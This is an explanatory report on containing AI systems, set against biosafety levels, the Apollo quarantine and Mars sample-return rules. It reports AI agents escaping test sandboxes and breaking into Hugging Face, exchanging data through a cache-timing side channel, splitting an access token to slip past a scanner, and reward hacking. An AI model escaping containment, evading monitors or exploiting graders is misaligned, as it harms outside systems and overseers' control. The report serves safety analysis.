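# Containment of AI systems: how seriously it has been studied and why it may be under-prioritised

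## What does it mean to contain an AI system?

Containing an AI system means setting limits on what it can reach, change or communicate with, and making those limits hold whatever the system tries to do. The idea comes from older fields. Microbiologists handle dangerous organisms in laboratories of graded strictness, and space agencies plan quarantine for rock and soil from other worlds because nobody knows enough about the contents to assume they are harmless. In AI containment, both the hazard and most of the barriers are software.

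In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing models for hacking skill when the models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". These were frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, and they were working as agents. An agent is a model that acts in steps through tools such as a browser or a command line. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for days. The model itself only produces text, and containment works at the point where the surrounding software turns that text into action.

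Containment is one of three ways to keep an AI system from doing harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted the month after the break-in, lists them as safeguards that reinforce one another. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Monitoring means watching the system's actions and reasoning so that people can intervene. The post also calls containment "security measures", which OpenAI defines as measures that limit what AI systems can access or affect.

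Suppose an agent could raise its test score by fetching the answer from a website it is not supposed to visit. A well-aligned agent does not visit the site. A contained agent may try to, but it cannot connect. A monitored agent may reach the site, but a person or another program then notices and stops the run. One way to tell containment from monitoring is to ask whether the limit still holds when no person or program is watching.

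The safeguards help each other. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring as a ladder: probes on the model's internal activity, then a second model that reviews what the probes flag, then an investigating agent and further automated investigation, and people at the top. Moving up the ladder takes time, so a barrier is useful even if it only slows an agent down. Alignment reduces how often agents try to get past the barrier. But in its August post, OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. Such containment would depend partly on the alignment of the defending models, which weakens the claim that it holds whatever an AI system tries to do.

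### One agent and everything it can reach

Suppose an agent in training is asked to find out which of two free statistics packages handles missing data better and to write a page about it. It is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and receives rewards for completing tasks. A grading program scores the page, and training adjusts the model to make whatever earned a high score more likely. This rewards tricks that the grader misses as much as it rewards good research. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* points out that a model could learn to bypass safety restrictions if doing so brings a higher score. An agent can therefore need containment even when nobody has given it a harmful aim.

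To do the job honestly, the agent has to read documentation, download both packages, run them on sample data and save the results. These tasks already require a good deal of access.

| What the agent can reach | What could go wrong | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files and programs in its workspace | It finds the grader's answers or tampers with the test | Sandbox |
| The physical machine underneath | It takes over the machine and every other job on it | Virtual machine |
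| Shared services, such as a store of software packages | It uses the service as a way out | Network filter, and minimal privileges on the service |
| The internet | It attacks outside systems or sends data to them | Network filter or, at the extreme, an air gap |
| Other agents in training at the same time | They pool answers or plans | Separate sandboxes, with approved channels only |
| Staff who read its output | It talks someone into running code or granting access | Human approval, by someone free to refuse |

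A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which untrusted code or an agent runs. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model requests, such as editing a PowerPoint file, and restrict which code the model can run and whether its actions affect anything outside. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, so code that escapes a sandbox inside one must still escape the virtual machine to reach the physical machine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a sandbox that restricts the model's privileges, a virtual machine that isolates the workload from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter that cuts the whole cluster of machines off from the internet.

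A network filter has to allow exceptions if the code inside needs anything from outside. The statistics task, for example, needs one to download its two packages. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) experimented with the environment in which ChatGPT runs code for its users, and found that ordinary outgoing connections from that code failed entirely. Package managers, the programs that download and install other software, could still fetch what they needed through internal relays that OpenAI curates, and a separate privileged tool could download from selected public addresses. Because a relay connects to both the inside and the outside, any flaw in it is a flaw in the containment, however good the sandbox is.

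An air gap removes the exceptions by physically separating a computer or network from every outside network. According to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that this would essentially require research groups to move into data centres "in Iowa or somewhere around the world". He called this a huge overhead and was unsure that the security benefit would justify it for a company acting alone. OpenAI's network perimeter serves the same purpose but appears to fall short of a strict air gap.

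Agents with no network connection between them may still communicate through a side channel, which is a path for information that the designers did not intend. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports an example from OpenAI's tests, in which agents exchanged information by changing data in a processor's cache, a small fast memory, and measuring how long the data took to load. A network filter could not have blocked this exchange because no message crossed a network.

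Human approval falls between containment and monitoring, because the system blocks an action automatically but a person decides whether to lift the block. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the common design, in which the system blocks forbidden actions and asks the user to approve sensitive ones. Each decision concerns a single action, so every step can look acceptable even when no reviewer would have approved the result of the whole sequence. In one case, a scanner stopped an agent because it detected an access token, a kind of digital key. The agent then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them later, so that the complete token never appeared in one piece. Technical barriers also don't cover the last row of the table very well, because the agent's page is useful only if somebody reads it.

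No single barrier looks sufficient, and the standard answer is defence in depth, which means using several barriers in series so that one failure does not release the hazard. In a hypothetical example, if an agent has a one in ten chance of defeating each of three barriers, and the chances are independent, it defeats all three one time in a thousand. If a single overlooked service opens all three, the chance stays close to one in ten. Even at one in a thousand, the chance of at least one escape over a thousand separate attempts is 63%, and reinforcement learning consists of a great many attempts.

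Containment therefore depends largely on whether the barriers fail for different reasons. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* lists several kinds of barrier: access controls, infrastructure hardening, limits on outgoing traffic, and monitoring. The August post adds a more specific design aim, that compromising one workload or supporting service should not by itself open a path to the internet or other internal networks.

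### Theft, escape and a hardened world

People use "containment" for at least three different undertakings, and confusing them makes it hard to judge how much work anyone has done.

When AI companies write about security, they often mean protecting a model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found weight security in 11 of them, but capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stricter safeguards apply, in only nine.

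An outsider can steal a model's abilities without a break-in. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how an outsider collects a model's answers and trains a second model on them, which can pick up the abilities without the safeguards. The most valuable material is the model's hidden step-by-step reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract this reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT‑6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT‑6.2 Astra with newer ones.

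Keeping a model from acting outside its bounds, the problem illustrated by the agent with the statistics packages, is different from protecting its weights from theft. A company might guard its weights well and still give its agents unrestricted internet access, so a large security budget is weak evidence about containment until one knows whether the money goes toward stopping intruders or restricting the model. The two problems overlap in some cases. A model that copied its own weights to an outside computer would be committing both theft and escape, and limits on outgoing traffic make both harder.

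Hardening the world assumes that a dangerous model is already loose, because it escaped, somebody stole it or its developer published the weights. Defenders then protect whatever the model might attack, for example by repairing vulnerable software, taking a power station's controls off the network or requiring several people to agree before anyone can open a critical system. This has an advantage over confining a single model, because it works against every model, whoever built it and whoever is using it. But the list of things to protect has no clear end, and AI developers have no authority over most of them, so they can contribute only in small ways. ETV Bharat reports that when OpenAI had its agents search its own research environments for weaknesses in the autumn of 2026, they found previously unknown software flaws, and the company contributed fixes to open-source projects.

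### Training, testing and release

How tightly a developer can contain a model depends on what the model needs to do at that stage. It needs to practise tasks during training and carry them out once it is a product.

A realistic copy of the world may be enough for training. By October 2026, OpenAI was training its frontier models with browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments that had no link to the live internet. The pages the models visited came from a stored and indexed copy of the web. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI says that training and most testing do not need the internet. The statistics agent would work almost as well offline, provided that the copy included the right documentation.

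The case for tight limits is also strongest at this stage. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training. Developers have to rely on containment when they cannot count on a model's alignment.

Tighter containment is not easy, however. UNN reports that an OpenAI security engineer objected on X to the suggestion that the company should just put the model in a sandbox. He wrote that training runs need access to many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, modify and test environments. It is also unknown how well a model trained on stored web pages will perform compared with one trained on the live web.

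Testing makes containment harder because evaluators have to remove some of a product's safeguards to find out what a model can do. OpenAI did this in the July tests. It later measured how readily a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure in the same kind of evaluation, and found that adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. The same model can therefore be far more dangerous during testing than as a product, so containment has to prevent harm that other safeguards would normally help prevent. Testers also want realistic conditions, which gives them a reason to loosen containment.

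OpenAI releases a model in two steps. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of OpenAI's account by the Chinese technology site IT之家, employees use the model for practical work during internal deployment, when it may have access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. In external deployment, customers use it. At both steps OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring, because the model needs access to be useful.

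A product limited to a stored copy of the web would be less useful for some tasks. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, a help page for business customers, recommends offline search for stable research and advises against it for work that needs real-time information, guaranteed access to a particular address or evidence fit for an audit. An agent that books trains, for example, needs a current timetable. Products still have barriers, as Willison's experiments showed, but someone has to open them wherever a task requires access to the outside world.

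All this suggests that containment should be strictest before release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, instead tied most of its requirements to release. One passage required sufficient safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" level of capability, and during development as well only for models at the "Critical" level. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks were now emerging earlier, during AI development. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the July break-in, so a safeguard that began at release would not have covered it.

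## How do biosafety and planetary protection contain hazards, and how well have they worked?

Microbiologists decide how tightly to contain an organism before the first experiment, often while they know little about it, and relax the limits as they learn more. Space agencies plan to treat rock from Mars the same way. Biologists can check their methods against a century of reported laboratory accidents, but planetary scientists have quarantined returning astronauts only during the Apollo programme, and it went badly.

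### Four levels of laboratory containment

Much of modern biosafety began in weapons research. Arnold Wedum, who directed safety at the US Army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick from 1944 to 1969, studied the risks of handling infectious organisms and developed practices, equipment and buildings to control those risks. The University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual*, which reproduces federal guidance, traces the later national rules to his work. In 1974 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, sorted human pathogens into four classes by how they spread and how severe a disease they cause, and introduced the idea of containment that becomes stricter as the hazard rises.

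That scheme dealt with organisms that had already made people ill. Molecular biologists had a harder problem, because they had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another and nobody knew whether the resulting organisms could be dangerous. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend some of these experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

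They had no accidents to learn from. They agreed to match containment to the best estimate of the risk, to make it part of each experiment's design, and to put off the most dangerous experiments. They also recommended building a barrier into the organism itself by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that a dropped flask would do little harm. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, published guidelines with four levels of physical containment and criteria for assigning experiments to them. It loosened the guidelines over the following years as biologists gained experience and the feared harms did not appear.

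The CDC and NIH then extended the approach to infectious organisms in general. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the current version of a manual first published in 1984, uses four biosafety levels. The table follows *Principles of Biosafety*, a chapter of the manual's fourth edition.

| Level | Example organisms | Primary barriers | Secondary barriers |
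| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | *Bacillus subtilis*, normally harmless to healthy adults | None in particular | A sink for washing hands |
| 2 | Salmonella, hepatitis B virus, HIV | A safety cabinet or sealed centrifuge cup for work that may splash or create aerosols | Sinks and equipment to decontaminate waste |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | A cabinet or other enclosed equipment for all handling | Controlled access, and ventilation that limits the release of aerosols |
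| 4 | Marburg and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever viruses | A gas-tight cabinet or a full-body suit with its own air supply | A separate building or isolated zone with special ventilation and waste treatment |

Primary barriers contain the hazard at its source. An open-fronted safety cabinet, for example, draws air inwards, away from the worker's face, and filters it before releasing it. Secondary barriers are features of the building that help contain anything that gets past the cabinet. Engineers keep the air pressure in a high-containment room below that of the corridor, so that air flows in through any gap. The suits worn at level 4 have higher pressure inside than outside, so that air flows out through any tear and keeps the virus away from the wearer.

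The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the organism. UNC notes that an organism in the third of the NIH's four risk groups does not automatically need a level 3 laboratory. Growing a large volume of a bacterium in liquid can be more dangerous than examining a small sample, because most handling of liquid cultures releases droplets into the air, and the smallest stay there. Laboratories also rely on engineering, but both the older and newer texts of the manual call strict adherence to good laboratory technique the most important element of containment.

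The laboratory's director has the main responsibility for assessing the risk and choosing the level. A biosafety officer and an institutional biosafety committee help review the choice. *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, from ABSA, the US biosafety profession's association, notes that the manual's sixth edition sets out their responsibility for reviewing the protocols of animal experiments. Institutions that take NIH money need the committee's approval for many experiments with recombinant DNA. So the person who wants to do an experiment is often the first to judge how dangerous it is, and colleagues at the same institution check that judgement. The manual is advisory, and its foreword states that the CDC and NIH do not intend it as regulation. Binding federal rules do cover the possession, use and transfer of "select agents", a US government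 list of especially dangerous organisms and toxins.

### What may come back from Mars

A sample from another world is the extreme case of an unknown organism, because it may not contain any organism. The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012) gives the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as the legal starting point. The treaty requires parties to explore other worlds without harmfully contaminating them and to avoid damage to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. Planetary scientists call the first problem forward contamination and the second back contamination.

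The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains the technical standards that the treaty lacks. Its policy sorts missions into five categories. Category I, for places of no interest to the study of life's origins, carries no requirements. The requirements increase up to category IV, which covers landers on worlds such as Mars. Category V covers everything that returns to Earth, and a Mars sample falls under its strictest form, "restricted Earth return".

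The version of the policy that the European Science Foundation described requires engineers to "break the chain of contact" with Mars. No uncontained hardware that has touched Mars, even indirectly, may return to Earth. Unless a proven process sterilises the samples, they must stay sealed until they are inside a receiving laboratory, and no portion may go to ordinary laboratories before tests for life and biological hazards. The mission also needs approval before it launches from Earth, before it leaves Mars and before it commits to re-entry.

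COSPAR's rules describe what to seal, but a spacecraft designer also needs to know how reliable the seal must be. From the late 1990s the working requirement was a chance below one in a million that a single unsterilised particle 0.2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) or more across would reach the Earth's environment. In 2011 the European Space Agency asked the European Science Foundation to check that requirement. The foundation's expert group kept the probability but lowered the size threshold to 0.01 micrometres. Microbiologists had by then found microbes between 0.10 and 0.15 micrometres across, and viruses are smaller still, as are gene transfer agents, virus-like particles that carry DNA between bacteria. If engineers could not meet the new threshold without weakening the containment overall, the group would tolerate a particle of up to 0.05 micrometres, less than half the width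 of the smallest free-living microbe on record.

The rule limits the release of a particle, whether or not it carries anything alive. The group chose this because engineers can estimate the chance that a seal fails, but nobody can calculate whether Mars has life, whether a given sample contains any, or whether it could survive and spread on Earth. The reasoning separates the risk into two factors:

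probability of harm = probability of release × probability of harm if there is a release

The requirement limits the chance of a release to one in a million but does not limit the chance that a release would cause harm. Even if harm were certain after a release, the total risk would stay below one in a million, and any reason to think Martian organisms are harmless lowers it further. The group illustrated this with Ulysses, a solar probe launched in 1990 with plutonium on board. A safety review estimated that if the plutonium escaped, it would raise any individual's lifetime risk of cancer by at most 1.5 in a million. The chance of an escape was below 1 in 100,000, so the overall added risk was about 1.5 in 100 billion.

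The one-in-a-million figure has less basis than its precision suggests. The group traced it to a 1973 US government notice on risks so small that regulators could treat them as zero. It later spread to rules on food, drinking water, chemicals and industrial accidents, though regulators differ on whether it means the risk per year or over a lifetime, and the risk of cancer or of death. The group found the number almost impossible to justify. The CDC calls the choice of the same figure for the sterility of surgical items "strictly arbitrary".

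Aviation has a firmer basis for its targets. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents. European regulators therefore set a target for new designs of one system-caused accident per ten million hours. They assumed there were a hundred possible failures and divided the target among them, which allowed each failure once per billion hours. The hundred was a guess, but flight records can show whether aircraft meet the overall target. Nobody will fly enough Mars missions to check a probability of one in a million.

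The group kept the one-in-a-million limit partly for practical reasons. Governments and the public already accepted that figure elsewhere, and it was strict enough to reveal design problems and costs early. The group also considered what the precautionary principle, the idea that serious uncertain risks call for action before the science is settled, would require. It settled on using the best available technology, with the probability limit as a minimum standard that engineers must meet even if they have to invent something new. The group rejected a ban on any activity not proven safe, which would cancel the mission because nobody can prove a Mars sample safe before studying it. It couldn't set a safety margin below the lowest harmful dose, because that requires observations of harm and there are none. Only allowing regulation despite the uncertainty seemed too weak, because the group expected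 the public to demand more.

*2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026), a review for the European Space Agency, has since reached much the same conclusion. The agency currently requires that the chance of releasing a particle of 0.01 micrometres or more in the first 100 years after launch from Mars be at most one in a million, and the reviewers found this still adequate. They thought the planned samples were very unlikely to contain living organisms, because the mission could not drill deep enough to reach material shielded from cosmic radiation, but still recommended keeping the requirement as strict. They were less confident than earlier reviewers that organisms from extreme environments cannot infect people, and wanted a new assessment if anyone found signs of life on Mars before the samples came back.

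Both reviews deal mostly with particles and hardware, but people may be the weaker point. The 2012 group was not asked to consider human factors, though it warned that people could make mistakes when handling the sample between the landing site and the laboratory. It recommended treating a Mars sample from the start like the most dangerous pathogens, which means using a level 4 laboratory. Nobody had designed that laboratory when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published *Black swans from MARS* (2023). In *Mars Sample Return Campaign*, Cowing (2026) announced a protocol for testing the samples, proposed by a team that NASA and the European Space Agency had assembled. Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* covers a more drastic proposal, to put the containment laboratory on the Moon.

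### The Apollo quarantine

In 1962 Carl Sagan, then a little-known astronomer, warned that lunar explorers might bring back organisms deadly to life on Earth. Most of his colleagues thought that nothing could live on the Moon, but Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, recounts that no politician was willing to take even that remote risk in public. The essay *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* cites as precedents the damage that smallpox did in the Americas and rats did on Pacific islands after people carried them there.

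NASA took most of the decade to settle on a plan, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes serious turf wars over it. Public health and agriculture authorities were involved because a lunar microbe might infect people or crops. NASA built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston to hold the astronauts, their spacecraft and the samples. Technicians would handle the rocks through gloves fixed into the walls of sealed chambers, while biologists would expose mice, quail, insects, shellfish and plants to lunar dust and watch for disease. The crew would stay in isolation until 21 days after leaving the Moon, on the assumption that any infection would be apparent by then.

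The weakest part of the plan was the journey to Houston. An early proposal would have kept the crew sealed in the capsule until a crane lifted it onto the recovery ship, but NASA considered both the wait in a hot, rolling capsule and the lift too dangerous. Instead, when Apollo 11 came down in the Pacific on 24 July 1969, a swimmer opened the hatch and passed in isolation suits. The astronauts put them on, climbed into a raft and wiped themselves down with disinfectant. A helicopter took them to the ship, where they entered a sealed trailer for the trip to Houston.

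By then the containment had already failed. IFLScience's *After returning from the moon the Apollo 11 crew quarantined* summarises the problems that the environmental historian Dagomar Degroot found in historical records. The capsule vented its air as it descended, which would have released any microbes on board into the atmosphere, and the open hatch then gave them a way into the ocean. The trailer and the laboratory could contain only microbes that had not already escaped.

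The laboratory also leaked. Gloves tore, chambers lost their seal, and workers exposed to lunar material had to join the astronauts in quarantine. Contamination may also have passed from people to returned equipment. In November 1969 the crew of Apollo 12 brought back a camera from an uncrewed probe that had landed on the Moon in 1967, and scientists in Houston found a common human mouth bacterium inside. Later reviewers thought it more likely that somebody had contaminated the camera while examining it than that the bacterium had survived for years on the Moon, as newspapers had reported.

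Degroot (2023), in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes*, reports that despite these weaknesses, NASA assured policymakers and the public that its safeguards were impermeable. By his account, officials understood that the quarantine would probably not contain a real organism. He concludes that if the Moon had harboured the kinds of microbes people thought most plausible, they would probably have infected the crew, reached the Pacific and escaped from the laboratory. Scoles, in *Cosmic luck*, reports that the safeguards were more inadequate than historians had generally known.

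The officials were weighing a danger that most scientists thought almost nonexistent against the known risk of drowning three astronauts. As it turned out, the Moon was sterile, and they were right to protect the crew. What they told the public is much harder to defend. If they thought the risk of contamination was too small to justify leaving the crew in the capsule, they could have said so. Because the Moon was sterile, nobody ever learned from experience how bad the quarantine was. NASA dropped it after Apollo 14, in 1971.

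### How often do laboratories leak?

Unlike the Apollo capsule, laboratories regularly contain something that can infect people, so their record is better evidence of whether containment works. According to UNC, four studies by the microbiologists Robert Pike and Edward Sulkin found 4,079 laboratory-acquired infections and 168 deaths between 1930 and 1978. A literature search covering the next 20 years found 1,267 infections with symptoms and 22 deaths. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found 309 infections and eight deaths.

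Going by these counts, recorded deaths fell from more than three a year to fewer than one every two years, while the amount of laboratory work grew. It is less clear how much of this fall is due to containment. Lynn Harding and Karen Byers, who compiled the middle survey, thought better equipment, engineering and training might have contributed. However, *Laboratory-acquired Infections Beyond Bioterrorism*, a clinicians' newsletter article, describes a study of workers at Fort Detrick from 1943 to 1989 in which infection rates did not fall appreciably when safety cabinets arrived in 1949. They dropped only later, partly because of effective vaccines. Vaccines protect a worker after the barrier has failed, so infection rates can fall even if barriers leak. But Fort Detrick handled unusually dangerous organisms, and the results from its early cabinets may not apply to modern ones.

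Most recent infections happened because somebody departed, or appeared to have departed, from procedure. Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69% of the 309 cases to procedural errors, compared with about 7% each for needlestick injuries and spills. However, 154 of the cases were caused by *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a frequent cause of food poisoning, and 109 of those came from a single US outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories. Without that organism, the share due to procedural errors falls to roughly 41%, which is still the largest known cause. In one case described in UNC's manual, a hospital laboratory worker mistakenly grew a *Brucella* bacterium on an open bench instead of in a cabinet, and eight of the 26 people in the laboratory caught it.

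A worker's infection is a failure of containment, but a limited one if it spreads no further. Blacksell and colleagues counted escapes separately and found 16, including 12 that went beyond the building's outer barriers. They attributed ten of the 16 to procedural errors and one to engineering. The other five had no stated cause. Most of the escapes infected nobody. Three involved the original SARS virus, in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The Beijing escape exposed 747 people and infected 11.

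By far the largest accident happened at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. The factory used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people contracted brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people usually catch from livestock. That is about 34 times the total number of laboratory-acquired infections in the same review. The average number of infections per accident is therefore a poor guide to the damage to expect, because a single large accident can account for most of the infections.

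Britain's two best-known escapes both started at sites where specialists knew the organism well. In August 1978, almost a year after the world's last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with the disease. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died in September, and her mother caught a mild case and recovered. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled up a duct, but a court later found the case against the university unproven, and nobody has established the route. Because of her death, most laboratories destroyed their smallpox stocks or handed them over. Only two official collections remain, but in 2014 staff moving laboratories at the NIH campus near Washington found old vials of the virus in a cold store.

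In 2007 the foot-and-mouth virus, which is harmless to nearly all people but devastating to cattle and pigs, escaped from a site at Pirbright in Surrey and reached nearby farms. A government research institute and a vaccine manufacturer shared the site, and both worked with the virus. The site treated its waste water to kill the virus, but contaminated water leaked from old, damaged drainage pipes before the final treatment, when it could still be infectious. Better bench technique or safety cabinets would not have prevented the leak. A later section covers why the organisations there tolerated bad drains.

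All these counts are too low, and nobody knows by how much. Pike and Sulkin acknowledged that many laboratories chose not to report infections or did not look for ones without symptoms. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* finds that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, which compiled its own list, describes every earlier list as incomplete, at least partly because the cases are self-reported. The counts also depend on how thoroughly reviewers search. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 human cases from 2000 to 2024, more than twice the earlier review's 309. The three additional years covered seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

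Canadian laboratories have to report incidents to the government, which allows a rough estimate of the gap. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counted 361 confirmed exposures between 2016 and 2022. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) described nine exposure incidents that led to infections, mostly in experienced, highly educated people. Blacksell and colleagues found only three Canadian cases in public sources for 2000 to 2021. Per year, mandatory reporting identified about 11 times as many. The numbers are tiny and the ratio could be quite different elsewhere, but it suggests that the published record misses most infections.

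Counts of incidents are also hard to interpret without knowing how much work was done. Byers and Harding, in *Laboratory-Associated Infections*, argue that systematic reporting would let biologists assess which containment practices work. The US figures for select agents allow a rough rate to be estimated. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, the CDC received 639 reports of releases from 2004 to 2010. A release can be a spill that never leaves the room, so a report doesn't necessarily mean an escape. Eleven of the reports involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person. Some 10,600 people had approval to work with these agents in 2010. If that number held throughout the period, there was about one reported infection per 6,800 person-years of work.

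Laboratory escapes that cause large outbreaks are probably easier to notice than those that infect a single technician, because patients turn up in hospitals and doctors look for a source. Any case of smallpox since its eradication is suspicious, but an escape is much harder to recognise when the disease is already circulating, as with tuberculosis or COVID-19, because an infection from the laboratory looks the same as one caught elsewhere.

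## Does the comparison with biological containment hold for AI?

AI companies and their critics have both borrowed from biosafety. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, set out AI Safety Levels "modeled loosely" on the US biosafety levels, to settle in advance which precautions a more dangerous model would need. Critics use the comparison to call for outside rules. On a personal website, Richardson argues that biology has already solved the problem that AI companies leave to self-regulation. This overstates biology's success, because the main US manual is advisory and laboratories usually choose their own biosafety level. After the July 2026 break-in, security researchers began calling that kind of failure an "AI lab leak", according to IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID*.

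### What Anthropic borrowed

The 2023 policy tied the protection of a model to what the model could do.

| Level | What the model can do | Protection of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous ability, such as weapons information too unreliable to use | Security against opportunistic attackers |
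| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of replicating by itself | Security that criminals are unlikely to defeat and that states can defeat only at significant expense |
| ASL-4 | Left undefined until Anthropic neared ASL-3 | Left undefined |

Anthropic used "containment" for the risks of merely possessing a powerful model, giving theft and escape during internal use as examples. Its containment measures for ASL-3 dealt almost entirely with theft. They covered security for weights and code, need-to-know limits on training techniques, and tests for signs of the next level. None restricted what a running agent could reach. Anthropic reasoned that an ASL-3 model probably couldn't survive on its own in the outside world, or get past even simple measures to stop it from taking its own weights. A biosafety level, by contrast, mostly describes the room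 and equipment used for the work.

Anthropic did not borrow biological containment's common standard or its outside approval. Biosafety level 3 means much the same thing in any laboratory that follows the US manual, but no other AI company has to use Anthropic's levels. Anthropic's board approved changes to its safety policy after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. The version in force from July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for outside reviewers who publish their criticisms of the company's risk reports, but an Anthropic employee still approves the decisions to develop or release a model. Anthropic now thinks that third parties should eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

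The lack of outside approval may matter more in AI than in biology. *Biosafety Regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, an essay whose author claims no expertise in biosafety, points out that laboratories have an obvious reason to protect their staff, who may catch the diseases they study. AI researchers run no comparable risk from their own experiments, and in July the first victim was another company. The essay concludes that AI guidelines may need to be legally binding even though the biosafety manual is not.

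Anthropic has since dropped part of the scheme it borrowed from biosafety levels. Its original policy already noted the difficulty that the higher AI levels would cover systems nobody had built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist. That policy matched each level of capability to the safeguards it required, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2026 policy keeps the levels as names for the protections already in place. For future models, Anthropic found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and now prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover.

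### Caution before knowledge

The comparison is strongest in the need to prepare for something nobody has seen. Biologists at Asilomar and planners of Mars missions had to do this for unknown organisms, and in 2023 Anthropic promised to do it for AI by defining each safety level before training models of the level below. To leave a margin for error, it would test a model each time its "effective compute" (roughly the computing power needed to reach the same ability without better methods) grew fourfold. The tests would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which Anthropic expected real danger, so a model that only just passed one test would reach the next at four-sixths, or about 67%, of the dangerous amount.

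In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to provide the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It dropped the number, which was more precise than the knowledge behind it. The one-in-a-million limit for Mars samples had the same flaw, but it was kept because it was a target for engineers rather than a forecast about the hazard.

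Biologists started with strict rules for recombinant DNA and relaxed them later, and Mars planners intend to do the same. Anthropic's policy worked in the opposite direction. It kept a model under the existing protections until a test showed warning signs, and then raised the protections. Each model usually resembles the one before it, so developers have some basis for guessing what it can do. This makes the approach less reckless, but it still depends heavily on the tests.

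Biosafety rules also aim not to depend on the experimenter's optimism, and Anthropic applied some of this principle to AI. It graded a model by its underlying abilities and ignored its training to refuse harmful requests, because a thief could cheaply remove that training. OpenAI's July test seems to have gone wrong on this point. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI mistakenly relied on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test.

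Both fields also use layers, but the resemblance is looser. A glove, a cabinet and a building's air pressure fail for different physical reasons, while the layers around an AI model are nearly all software. Anthropic's planned ASL-3 safeguards for released models had four layers: control over who gets access, instant filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring, and detection of successful attacks afterwards. Testers often switch such filters off to see what a model can do, whereas a virologist can find out how deadly a virus is without taking off her gloves. News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the Claude models that broke into three organisations during tests were running without such filters.

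### A hazard that looks for the way out

A torn glove in a laboratory usually has no consequences, because the pathogens in the cabinet are not trying to get out. An AI agent with a reason to leave may try thousands of routes. IBTimes UK reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that its attacker took over four and a half days in July. Most failed, but the attacker needed only one working route.

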